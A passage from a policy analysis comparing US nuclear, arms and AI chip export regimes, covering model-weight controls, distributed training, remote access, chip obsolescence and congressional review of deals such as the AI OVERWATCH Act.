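3. Is it going to a destination or company that the rule covers? The 2024 text named certain groups of countries, and companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule now covers destinations worldwide.

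If the chip passes all three steps, it is subject to the EAR, but its holder may not need a licence. The rule gives BIS authority over a Taiwanese chip on its way to Germany, for example, without requiring a licence for every such delivery.

The nuclear regime has a similar provision for plants built with sensitive American technology, but that provision depends on the buyer's guarantee. The foreign direct product rule applies American law to foreign manufacturers whose governments have given no such guarantee. Its practical strength probably comes from those manufacturers' need for American tools and software. If China could make comparable chips without them, the rule would not cover those chips.

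BIS can also attach conditions to an individual licence that are stricter than the general rules, such as forbidding a resale that would otherwise need no permission. The conditions in the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain are not public, so outsiders can't tell what either company must do before it resells a chip.

BIS reviews H200 sales to China case by case only when the chips are exported from the United States. Covington notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to re-export them from another country. A Gulf company therefore could not easily resell its H200s to a Chinese buyer, even if that buyer might qualify for a direct shipment.

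### One buyer, three requests

Suppose the UAE wants to pass on three American products to Egypt: a year's supply of fresh reactor fuel, an armoured vehicle and a rack of 72 GB300 chips that belongs to G42.

The Emirati government would need US approval to transfer the fuel to Egypt. Egypt is not in Kerr and Nikitin's table of current Section 123 agreements, so it would first have to accept the necessary conditions. The Energy Secretary would then follow the procedure for a subsequent arrangement. A request to send used fuel to Egypt for reprocessing would also go to Congress and face the stricter test of timely warning.

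To transfer the vehicle to Egypt, the Emirati government would ask for the US President's consent, and Egypt would probably have to promise not to pass it on. The President would not have to notify Congress about one vehicle that cost $1 million new, but he would have to for a group of 14, assuming that they count as major defence equipment.

G42 would need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to re-export a rack of AI chips from the UAE to Egypt, because Egypt is in a country group that requires one. Under the general rules, neither the Emirati nor the Egyptian government would have to promise anything, and Congress would have no vote. If G42 sent the rack to Morocco instead, it would usually need no licence unless the original approval required one or the chips were for certain Chinese or other restricted users. Transferring American-supplied nuclear fuel or a military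 vehicle to either country would require American consent.

Transferring the rack within the UAE could also require a licence. G42 could transfer it to an American company on the approved list without one, but would need one to transfer it to an unlisted Emirati state corporation.

| | Fuel load | Armoured vehicle | Rack of 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The Emirati government | The Emirati government | G42, and then any later holder |
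| Who gives consent? | The Energy Secretary, with other agencies | The President | BIS, with other agencies |
| What must Egypt accept? | The American nuclear conditions | Usually a written promise not to pass it on | No government promise under the general rules |
| How long does the duty last? | Safeguards last as long as the UAE holds the material, even after the agreement ends | The statute sets no end date | As long as BIS keeps the controls |
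| Does it cover what the goods produce? | Yes, including plutonium | Not in an ordinary sale | No, unless a licence condition says so |

The last row of the table matters much more for chips than for arms, because chips can create something valuable, while an armoured vehicle in ordinary use doesn't create another weapon that its owner could sell. The arms law does cover weapons that countries produce together in a formal cooperative project.

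### Who controls a trained model?

A model trained on supplied chips is the closest counterpart to plutonium from a supplied reactor. The buyer can send the model abroad and keep the chips. The 72-chip rack in the example could not produce a frontier model, because it would need about 44 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. But the 35,000 chips approved for each Gulf company could perform that many in 33 days.

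The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A companion foreign direct product rule extended this control to some models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology, which made it quite similar to the nuclear rule on produced material.

The control had large exemptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it did not cover models with widely available weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export the controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under arms embargoes. BIS also planned security conditions for storing the most advanced American models abroad, much as Section 123 requires approval for sites that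 store plutonium.

Although BIS never enforced the rule, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded in May that it was still legally in effect and that BIS should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to act on a violation. BIS removed the control in November 2026, which ended the uncertainty about future exports. The foreign direct product rule for chips does not cover model weights either, since it applies only to listed computing items.

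The conditions for selling H200s to China still include a narrower control. If the Chinese buyer rents out computing capacity, the exporter must certify that the buyer will not transfer model weights to users BIS has not authorised. The buyer also may not give prohibited users remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These terms are the closest current equivalent to the nuclear rule, but they apply only to certain buyers, and Beijing has largely blocked the trade.

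No publicly known term places the same duty on G42 or Humain. As far as outsiders can tell, either company could train a very large model on its American chips and sell a copy abroad without US approval, although it would need a US licence to send even one rack of those chips to Egypt.

### A consent clause for models

A future chip agreement could require the buyer to obtain U.S. consent before transferring the weights of any model trained on the supplied chips using more than 10²⁶ operations. Without this threshold, the United States could also veto transfers of ordinary software, such as a hospital's program for reading X-rays, and few governments would accept that.

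The clause would also have to cover models derived from the original. A company could fine-tune a controlled model, or use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold, and then sell the result. The nuclear rule on changes in form or content addresses a similar problem, but unlike used fuel, a model can help produce any number of others, and it would often be hard to prove where they came from.

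Proving which chips trained a model would also be difficult. Weights carry no reliable trace of the hardware, so BIS would need records from the data centre. A buyer might do part of the training on Chinese chips and argue that the clause did not apply. To prevent this, the clause could follow the nuclear approach and cover the whole model if any substantial part of the training used supplied chips.

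Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The Diffusion Rule exempted published models, so a buyer could have escaped the control by publishing a model. A chip agreement could instead treat publication as a transfer that needs consent.

American constitutional law could complicate a general system for licensing model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any such system should still include First Amendment protections. A promise from a foreign government in return for chips would probably raise fewer constitutional problems than a rule for American developers.

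Even a well-written clause would be weaker than its nuclear counterpart. If the United States approves a shipment of used fuel and later regrets it, it can still try to find and recover the fuel. A company that sends someone a model keeps its own copy, and the recipient can make more, so a right to demand the model back would be almost useless. The clause would do little against secret copying. It would be more useful against an open commercial deal, such as G42 licensing a frontier model to a Chinese partner, because the partner would struggle to sell services based on the model without anyone noticing.

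## Writing terms for chips that are divisible, remotely usable and short-lived

A chip agreement that copied the wording of a reactor agreement would have large gaps. The UAE's four reactors at Barakah will stay where they are, only operators at the site can run them, and they have a design life of 60 years. By contrast, someone could take a few racks of chips from Abu Dhabi's AI campus and use them elsewhere, customers abroad can use the chips over a network, and most of the chips will be out of date within a few years.

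### Losing one per cent of a site

Epoch AI expects the first stage of Stargate UAE to have the computing capacity of about 250,000 of Nvidia's H100s, an older chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. A GB300 performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100, so that capacity equals roughly 100,000 GB300s.

One per cent of that site would be 1,000 GB300s, or 14 racks. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $25,000. A GB300 costs more than an H100 but less per operation, so the missing chips would be worth between $25 million and $63 million.

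At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, the 1,000 missing GB300s perform 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than three years, which is too slow for a frontier model. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That site then had the capacity of about 370,000 H100s. At the same rate per unit of capacity, the missing chips could complete one such run in a little over six months. They could also run a model with a trillion weights. Each group of eight chips would hold one set of the weights and generate about 20 streams of text at once, or 2,500 across all 125 groups.

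Reactor fuel is a better comparison for chips than a whole reactor, because one per cent of a reactor is scrap metal. One per cent of a large reactor's annual fuel is about 200 kilograms, which a country with centrifuges could turn into about 10 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium. That is less than the IAEA's unit for a dangerous loss of highly enriched uranium, a "significant quantity", which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Stolen fuel would also be useless for a bomb without more enrichment, whereas stolen chips would work in any building with enough power and cooling.

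Small losses can also add up across many sites. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 per chip, the gap would equal at most about 130,000 H100s, and probably fewer, because servers contain other expensive parts.

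Nuclear safeguards handle divisible goods by keeping accounts of the fuel, and a chip agreement could do the same. The buyer would give BIS the chips' serial numbers and report every chip that it moved, sold or scrapped. The agreement should also set a cumulative limit on unexplained losses, so that a buyer could not lose 100 chips a month and treat each loss as trivial. Faulty chips need their own rule, since operators regularly remove them for repair. The simplest rule would be for the supplier to replace a chip only after receiving the old one or proof of its destruction.

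### Training across separate sites

Whoever holds the chips can spread them across several sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of the data and combine their results after every step. This needs extremely fast connections, so developers have usually trained a model in one building or on one campus.

A method called DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps. The sites then calculate the average change:

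Δ = average over all sites of (weights at the last exchange − the site's current weights)

A second procedure uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site continues training from the updated weights. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Suppose a buyer splits 35,000 GB300s equally between two cities and trains a model with a trillion weights. If each step covers 60 million word fragments, each site processes 30 million in about 10 seconds, so 500 steps take almost an hour and a half. If the sites then compress each weight's change to 4 bits, they must send 4 × 10¹² bits in each direction, which takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 5 gigabits a second. They can send most of this while training continues. A large data-centre company could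 easily afford such a connection.

The experiments so far have used smaller models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) divided the chips into eight groups that trained without waiting for one another. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights performed about as well as they did with ordinary training. The 5-billion-weight model, for example, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 with ordinary training. The groups needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth that ordinary training needs.

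The same team mixed two types of Google chip. The slowest groups ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, even before the team added further delays. The resulting model was about as good as one trained with every group waiting for the slowest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar run, in which a model with 12 billion weights was trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second and matched the quality of training in a single data centre.

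These models are about a hundred times smaller than the one in the example, so the results do not prove that the method works at the frontier. But some companies already train very large models at more than one site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* mentions GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers trained across multiple clusters.

Epoch AI is more sceptical about training by volunteers over the internet. By December 2025 the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. That doubt is less reassuring for a chip agreement, because a company such as Humain or G42 would not depend on volunteers. The largest active network that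 Epoch AI found performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, slightly less than the 1,000 GB300s in the example of a 1 per cent loss.

Limits on chips per site and special treatment for small orders would therefore be easy to get around. The exemption for small buyers in the March 2026 draft relied on software that prevented large clusters, but DiLoCo does not need a large cluster. Epoch AI cites research in which splitting training across eight groups of chips instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 35 separate clusters of 1,000 GB300s would be about half as effective as a single site with 35,000. They would need a little over two months to match a run of 10²⁶ operations that the single site could finish in one.

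The agreement should instead count together the chips of the buyer and all its affiliates, in every country. Any limit on training should apply to the total operations used to train one model, wherever the buyer performs them.

### Using chips that never move

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. If a Chinese company rents time on chips in Malaysia, the chips do not move. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS therefore does not treat cloud computing services as exports. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that this allowed data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East to sell compute to Chinese companies that could not have imported the chips. A provider may still need a licence in some cases, such as when the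 customer gains access to controlled technology or when Americans support certain restricted activities.

BIS partly closed this gap in November 2026 by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies from arms-embargoed countries. The rule uses BIS's existing power over the hardware and does not regulate the rental itself. A customer could still try to split its work among several data centres so that none provides a large amount.

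The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct power over remote access. According to Freshfields, the bill applies when a foreign person uses an American-controlled item over a network from a different location. BIS could then require licences and impose penalties. The bill covers uses that "could pose a serious risk" to American national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

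An earlier version of the bill, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version 369 to 22 in January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill the month before, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Senate had still not voted by late July. Freshfields gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence policy act. By mid-October the House had passed its version of that act, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

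The Remote Access Security Act would not restrict anyone immediately, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would first have to decide which chips, customers and uses to cover. A brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

A chip agreement can address remote access without a new law by requiring the data centre's operator to check its customers. The operator would find out who owns each customer, treat affiliated companies as one customer, keep records of use and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Two members of the House proposed a weaker measure in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).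 A voluntary system would probably miss many cases, because a provider that reports a customer may lose that customer's business.

Cloud companies charge by the hour, so chip-hours are a convenient unit for the agreement. On the same assumptions as before, 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million GB300-hours. The agreement could require a provider to file a report when one customer uses a tenth of that in a year. If a customer rented 7 million hours from each of four providers, all four would report it. BIS could then add up the hours if the reports identified the same owner.

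Identity checks have limits, since a customer can hide behind a shell company or resell its access. IFP recommends offering foreign customers confidential computing, a hardware-based method that protects data while the chip processes it. This would reassure a government that did not want an American company to read its files. But while the operator would still know who was using the chips and for how long, it would know much less about what they were doing. That would make a limit on hours easier to enforce than a ban on a particular activity.

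Remote access can also let a buyer use more chips than its own cap allows. If QAI could rent all 200,000 chips that Qatar's deal reserves for American operators, it would have three times its own allocation. The buyer can also use chips outside its own country. Epoch AI lists G42 and Anthropic as users of Lake Mariner, a data centre in New York State, and expected the site to reach the capacity of 270,000 H100s by the end of October 2026. A cap on G42's chips in the UAE would not cover its share of that site.

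A chip deal should probably have two caps. One would cover the chips a buyer owns or has on its territory, because it could seize or resell them. The other would cover the compute the buyer uses for its own models, including compute it rents abroad. G42's chips would count towards the first cap even if G42 rented them to a French hospital, but the hospital's work would not count towards the second.

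### How quickly chips lose their importance

A 30-year Section 123 agreement covers only half the design life of the UAE's reactors. AI chips generally last several years, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that people disagree about the exact figure. Chips lose commercial importance before they break. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, and by January 2026 the chip brought in less than 10 per cent of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

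If world compute grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed stock of chips has this share after t years:

share after t years = initial share / gᵗ

World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table also shows what would happen if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year.

| Annual growth of world compute | Time for the share to halve | Share left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
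|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 67% | 30% | 13% |
| 2.6-fold | 9 months | 38% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |

In November 2025, G42 and Humain were each approved for 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. Each allocation was about 0.56 per cent of the 15.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated existed worldwide the following month. If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year, the same chips will make up 0.03 per cent of it by the end of 2028. To keep its original share, a buyer would by then need about 615,000 GB300s, slightly more than the 600,000 chips in Humain's full plans. A purchase that looks enormous today could therefore be a fairly modest share of the world total by the time the last chips arrive.

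Growth this fast cannot continue for 30 years and may already be slowing. According to Epoch AI, the compute added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A negotiator who wrote today's growth rate into a long agreement would very likely get the later years wrong.

How much this matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If Washington mainly wants to stay ahead of the buyer, a stock of old chips soon becomes unimportant. But some dangers do not depend on who is ahead. In 2031 the 35,000 chips will still perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and better algorithms will probably let them train a more capable model than they can now. Google's experiment with mixed hardware also suggests that an owner could combine old chips with newer ones.

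The buyer's duties should therefore not end when its chips reach a certain age. They should last as long as the buyer controls the chips, as safeguards on nuclear material do under Section 123. This rule would also stop a buyer from selling its old chips to anyone it liked after replacing them. A chip agreement could also judge each old chip by its original performance, whatever its resale value, much as the AECA uses original cost.

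### Caps, duration and renewal

These problems require different terms, which the table lists. BIS could put the general duties in a long-term agreement and the numbers in an annex that the governments revise more often.

| | Cap | Duration | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are divisible | Add up the chips of all affiliates, at every site | Duties follow each chip until the buyer proves its destruction or return | BIS checks the inventory before it approves more chips |
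| Customers can use them remotely | Count rented chip-hours as well as owned chips | The operator keeps its records for several years after a rental ends | The operator checks each customer's ownership again |
| They quickly become outdated | Set the number in GB300 equivalents for a year or two at a time | The general duties last much longer than any permission to buy | The governments set a new number from recent data |

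A cap in GB300 equivalents is better than a cap on the number of chips, because each new generation is more powerful. The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100. If a later chip improved on the GB300 by the same factor, the UAE's preliminary limit of 500,000 chips a year would allow the equivalent of 1.25 million GB300s.

The governments could instead raise the cap automatically in line with world compute. This would spare them repeated negotiations, but it would also let the buyer train ever larger models without anyone deciding that this was safe. A better compromise would be to raise the cap for ordinary use automatically but keep a fixed limit on the operations used to train any single model.

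Recent chip permissions already have fairly short terms. G42's exemption lasts about nine months, long enough for world compute to double at the current rate. Qatar's deal runs through 2028, by which time world compute could be more than seven times as large as when the department announced the deal. Two years seems a reasonable term for a set number of chips, but it is short for a company that has to finance a data centre. The agreement could reduce the company's uncertainty by promising renewal unless BIS finds a breach or a specific new danger. It should also guarantee parts for chips the buyer already has.

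### Advantages for the supplier

Short chip lifespans give the United States some leverage when a deal comes up for renewal. A reactor buyer keeps its main equipment for decades, while a chip buyer must buy again every few years or fall behind. At current growth rates, a buyer that lost access to new chips would have only 6 per cent of its original share of world compute after three years. This should deter a buyer that wants to compete at the frontier, but it would matter much less to a government that already had enough chips for its purposes.

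Large sites are also easy to see. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. As another check, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Distributed training may not replace large sites soon. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but predicts that companies will build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

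But satellites would not reveal the loss of 1,000 chips. At 2 to 3 kilowatts each, the chips would draw 2 to 3 megawatts, about as much as the centrifuges that enrich fuel for a large reactor, and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Location checks on individual chips would be more likely to detect a loss this small.

Because chips are divisible, the supplier can also deliver them gradually, which it could not usefully do with a reactor. An exporter could deliver Qatar's 300,000 chips in eight quarterly shipments of 37,500, for example. If an inventory check found too many chips missing, BIS could hold back the next shipment without closing the data centres already working.

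## Getting a deal past Congress

The Commerce Department agreed to authorise 300,000 chips for Qatar without needing a vote in Congress or even a waiting period. At $25,000 each, the price of an older H100, those chips would cost $7.5 billion. An arms sale of that size would have to go to Congress for review, and so would any Section 123 agreement. But Congress has never blocked an arms sale or a nuclear agreement with a resolution of disapproval. It has had more influence through private negotiation and ordinary legislation.

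### How Congress reviews an arms sale

Section 36 of the AECA requires the administration to notify Congress of large sales before it makes a formal offer or issues an export licence. These are the thresholds in the 2020 edition of the U.S. Code:

| | NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Major defence equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
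| Other defence articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction services, in government sales | $300 million | $200 million |
| Review period | 15 calendar days | 30 calendar days |

If Congress does nothing during the review period, the sale can go ahead. Both chambers must pass a joint resolution of disapproval to stop it. In the Senate, a single member can usually force a vote, because the resolution's supporters can move to take it away from a committee that has not acted within ten days. The House has no such procedure, so its Foreign Affairs Committee can prevent a vote by doing nothing. Congress can also pass an ordinary law to stop or change a sale at any time before delivery.

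The State Department first submits a proposed arms sale for informal review by the chair and senior minority member of each of two committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations. Any of the four can ask questions or place a "hold" on the sale. The law does not require the department to respect a hold, but the department usually does because it needs these committees for other business.

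Turkey's request for new F-16s shows how powerful a hold can be. Turkey asked for the aircraft in 2021, but committee leaders held up the sale, partly because Turkey was delaying Sweden's entry into NATO. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership on 23 January 2024. Three days later, the Biden administration formally notified Congress of the $23 billion sale, which Congress never voted to disapprove.

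The President can skip the formal waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires the sale in the interests of national security. He must give Congress a detailed justification, but he doesn't need Congress to agree with it. The first Trump administration used this power in May 2019 for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. A senior senator had been holding up the sale of some of the munitions for about a year. The Biden administration used the same power to sell tank ammunition to Israel in December 2023.

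### Why a majority is no longer enough

Congress once had a much stronger veto. Under the original AECA, it could stop a sale with a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the President does not sign. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 for a resolution to block the sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The Senate rejected it 52 to 48 after President Reagan gave written assurances about how the kingdom would use the aircraft. If three senators had changed sides, Congress would have blocked the sale.

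The Supreme Court ended this system in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had overturned an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, stay in the United States. The Court ruled that the House could not do this alone, because an act that changes people's legal rights must pass both chambers and go to the President for signature or veto. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the President, so the ruling also undermined Congress's veto over arms sales and nuclear agreements.

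Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, for nuclear agreements in 1985 and for arms sales in 1986. The President can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override him. If every member votes, the President needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain the veto.

### Ninety days for a nuclear agreement

Congress reviews a Section 123 agreement for longer than an arms sale. The President first sends the text and the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement to the two foreign affairs committees and consults them for at least 30 days. Over the next 60 days, the committees hold hearings and make recommendations to their chambers. Presidents normally submit everything at once, so the two periods run back to back and total 90 days.

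Congress's review period is measured in days of "continuous session". Weekends and short breaks count, but the law excludes breaks of more than three days by either chamber. If Congress adjourns for good at the end of its two-year term, the count restarts in the next Congress. An administration that submits an agreement late in an election year therefore risks having to defend it before newly elected members.

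An ordinary agreement takes effect after the 90 days as long as just over a third of either chamber supports the President. If he has exempted the agreement from any of the nine criteria, majorities in both chambers must pass a resolution of approval. The stricter rule makes sense because the criteria are law. If an exempted agreement could take effect without a vote of approval, a President could set aside a legal requirement whenever his opponents lacked the votes to override his veto.

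Congress does not have to vote to approve the Saudi agreement, because the Additional Protocol is not one of the nine criteria. If Congress had made it a tenth, the administration would have needed majorities in both chambers to approve the same agreement.

### The record since 1986

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, the first year of the new rules. Both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, by 356 to 62 in the House and 73 to 22 in the Senate. Reagan vetoed the resolution and removed from the sale the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, which worried members most. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short, and the sale went ahead without the Stingers.

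The 2019 resolutions were much less successful. After the emergency declaration that May, the Senate passed resolutions against all 22 sales, and the widest margin was 53 to 45. The House passed three of them, and President Trump vetoed all three on 24 July. The best override attempt won 46 votes to 41 in the Senate, but needed 58. The sales went ahead, although many members were angry with Saudi Arabia about the war in Yemen and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

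In December 2020, opponents of the $23 billion arms package for the UAE failed to win a majority in the Senate. Motions to bring up two resolutions to block sales in the package, including the F-35, lost 46 to 50 and 47 to 49. The UAE suspended the F-35 talks a year later over the conditions on the aircraft, so the sale failed in negotiations between the two governments even though Congress had not blocked it.

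Congress has sometimes found it easier to restrict a nuclear agreement than to block it. In 1985 it approved the agreement with China but barred exports until the President certified, among other things, that China had given clear assurances that it would not help other countries get nuclear weapons. Reagan signed the restriction because it came with approval of an agreement he wanted. No President made the certification until 1998.

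### The 2026 vote on Saudi Arabia

House Democrats introduced a resolution against the Saudi nuclear agreement in September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey followed with a joint resolution of disapproval on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

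The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13* gave 13 December as the latest date for a Senate vote, 111 days after President Trump submitted the agreement on 24 August. That is three weeks longer than the statutory 90 days, probably because recesses do not count toward the 90.

On 1 December the two sponsors said they expected the vote late that week or early the next, but no result had been reported by 5 December. Zengerle thought the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January. Even if it passed, the President could veto it. The sponsors said they mainly wanted senators to go on record and would keep trying to stop or restrict the agreement after Democrats took control.

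Members have had a poor basis for judging the agreement. The Arms Control Association complains that Congress held no public hearings and that key documents are still classified. A White House official defended the agreement as purely civilian and good for American industry. Attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement on Saudi infrastructure have also raised the question of whether the kingdom could protect its reactors.

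The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement will probably enter into force in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. AGSI expects that the next Congress could still use legislation, oversight and budgets to make the agreement difficult to carry out. New restrictions like those on China in 1985 would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so Democrats would have the best chance of passing them by attaching them to a bill he wanted to sign.

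### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would apply the arms procedure to some chip exports. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), covers exports to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also covers exports to companies elsewhere if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rules by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia.

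The bill applies to chips for data centres that are already on the Commerce Department's control list, and to others that pass any of several technical tests. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is at least 4,800. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. Slower chips also qualify if they have enough performance per square millimetre, or if they move at least 1,400 gigabytes of data a second to and from memory.

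The memory test matters because of chips like Nvidia's H20, designed for China under earlier American limits. The H20 scores only about 2,370 for processing, but its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes of data a second. Fast memory is especially useful for running models, so a limit based only on processing would miss much of the chip's value.

BIS would need to approve a separate licence for each covered export, because the bill forbids general licences. At least 30 days before approving one, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the full application. This would include the number of chips, the user and the licence conditions. BIS would also have to certify that:

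- enforceable measures ensure that the user has not supported the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a listed country, and will not do so;
- the export will not reduce the supply of such chips to American customers;
- the export will not harm the American lead over that country in total installed computing power.

The first certification would be very hard to make for China, where the law can require companies to assist the security services. The bill requires BIS to explain how the licence conditions deal with such laws. The third certification would also be difficult if BIS took it literally. Any large shipment adds to China's total capacity, so BIS would have to argue that American capacity was growing fast enough to make up for it.

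Congress could then stop the licence with a joint resolution, using the Senate procedure for arms sales. The table compares the different reviews.

| | Arms sale | Ordinary nuclear agreement | Nuclear agreement with an exemption | AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Set in dollars | None | None | None |
| Review period | 15 or 30 calendar days | 90 days of continuous session | 90 days of continuous session | 30 days |
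| If Congress does nothing | The sale can go ahead | The agreement can take effect | The agreement cannot take effect | BIS can issue the licence |
| Emergency exception | Yes | No | No | No |

The bill would let an American company that qualifies as a "trusted United States person" send chips to any country not on the list without the usual licences, as long as the company or its subsidiaries kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, undergo annual checks and keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States. Owners based in the listed countries could hold no more than 10 per cent of the company.

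The Act would therefore not give Congress a vote on chips for G42, Humain or Qatar's QAI. Its review would affect a Gulf company only if that company passed chips to a business from one of the listed countries. The exemption could even reduce American oversight in the region. A trusted cloud company could fill a data centre in Abu Dhabi without applying for a licence, and Congress would be relying on the company's standards instead of a review.

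### From Mast's bill to the defence act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying partner of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reported that a coalition wrote to Congress in June, asking it to add the bill to the annual defence policy act and to treat advanced AI chip exports like foreign military sales.

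Senator Jim Banks' office announced on 14 July that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's defence bill (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). But according to an article the office posted the next day, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), the act was one of three chip bills that would go into a package of amendments, and much about the Senate's bill was still undecided. The other two were the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after export, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

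Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In 2025 Nvidia had helped keep a different measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the previous defence act, but this time it was less successful. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

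Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. The leaders had not published the final text by 4 December. Both chambers must still pass it, and the President must sign it.

The agreed version appears to differ from Mast's in how it treats older chips. Mast's 2025 text would have cancelled every existing licence for covered chips, including H200s. BIS would then have had to refuse new licences until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. The text set no deadline for the strategy, so a slow administration could have prolonged the ban indefinitely.

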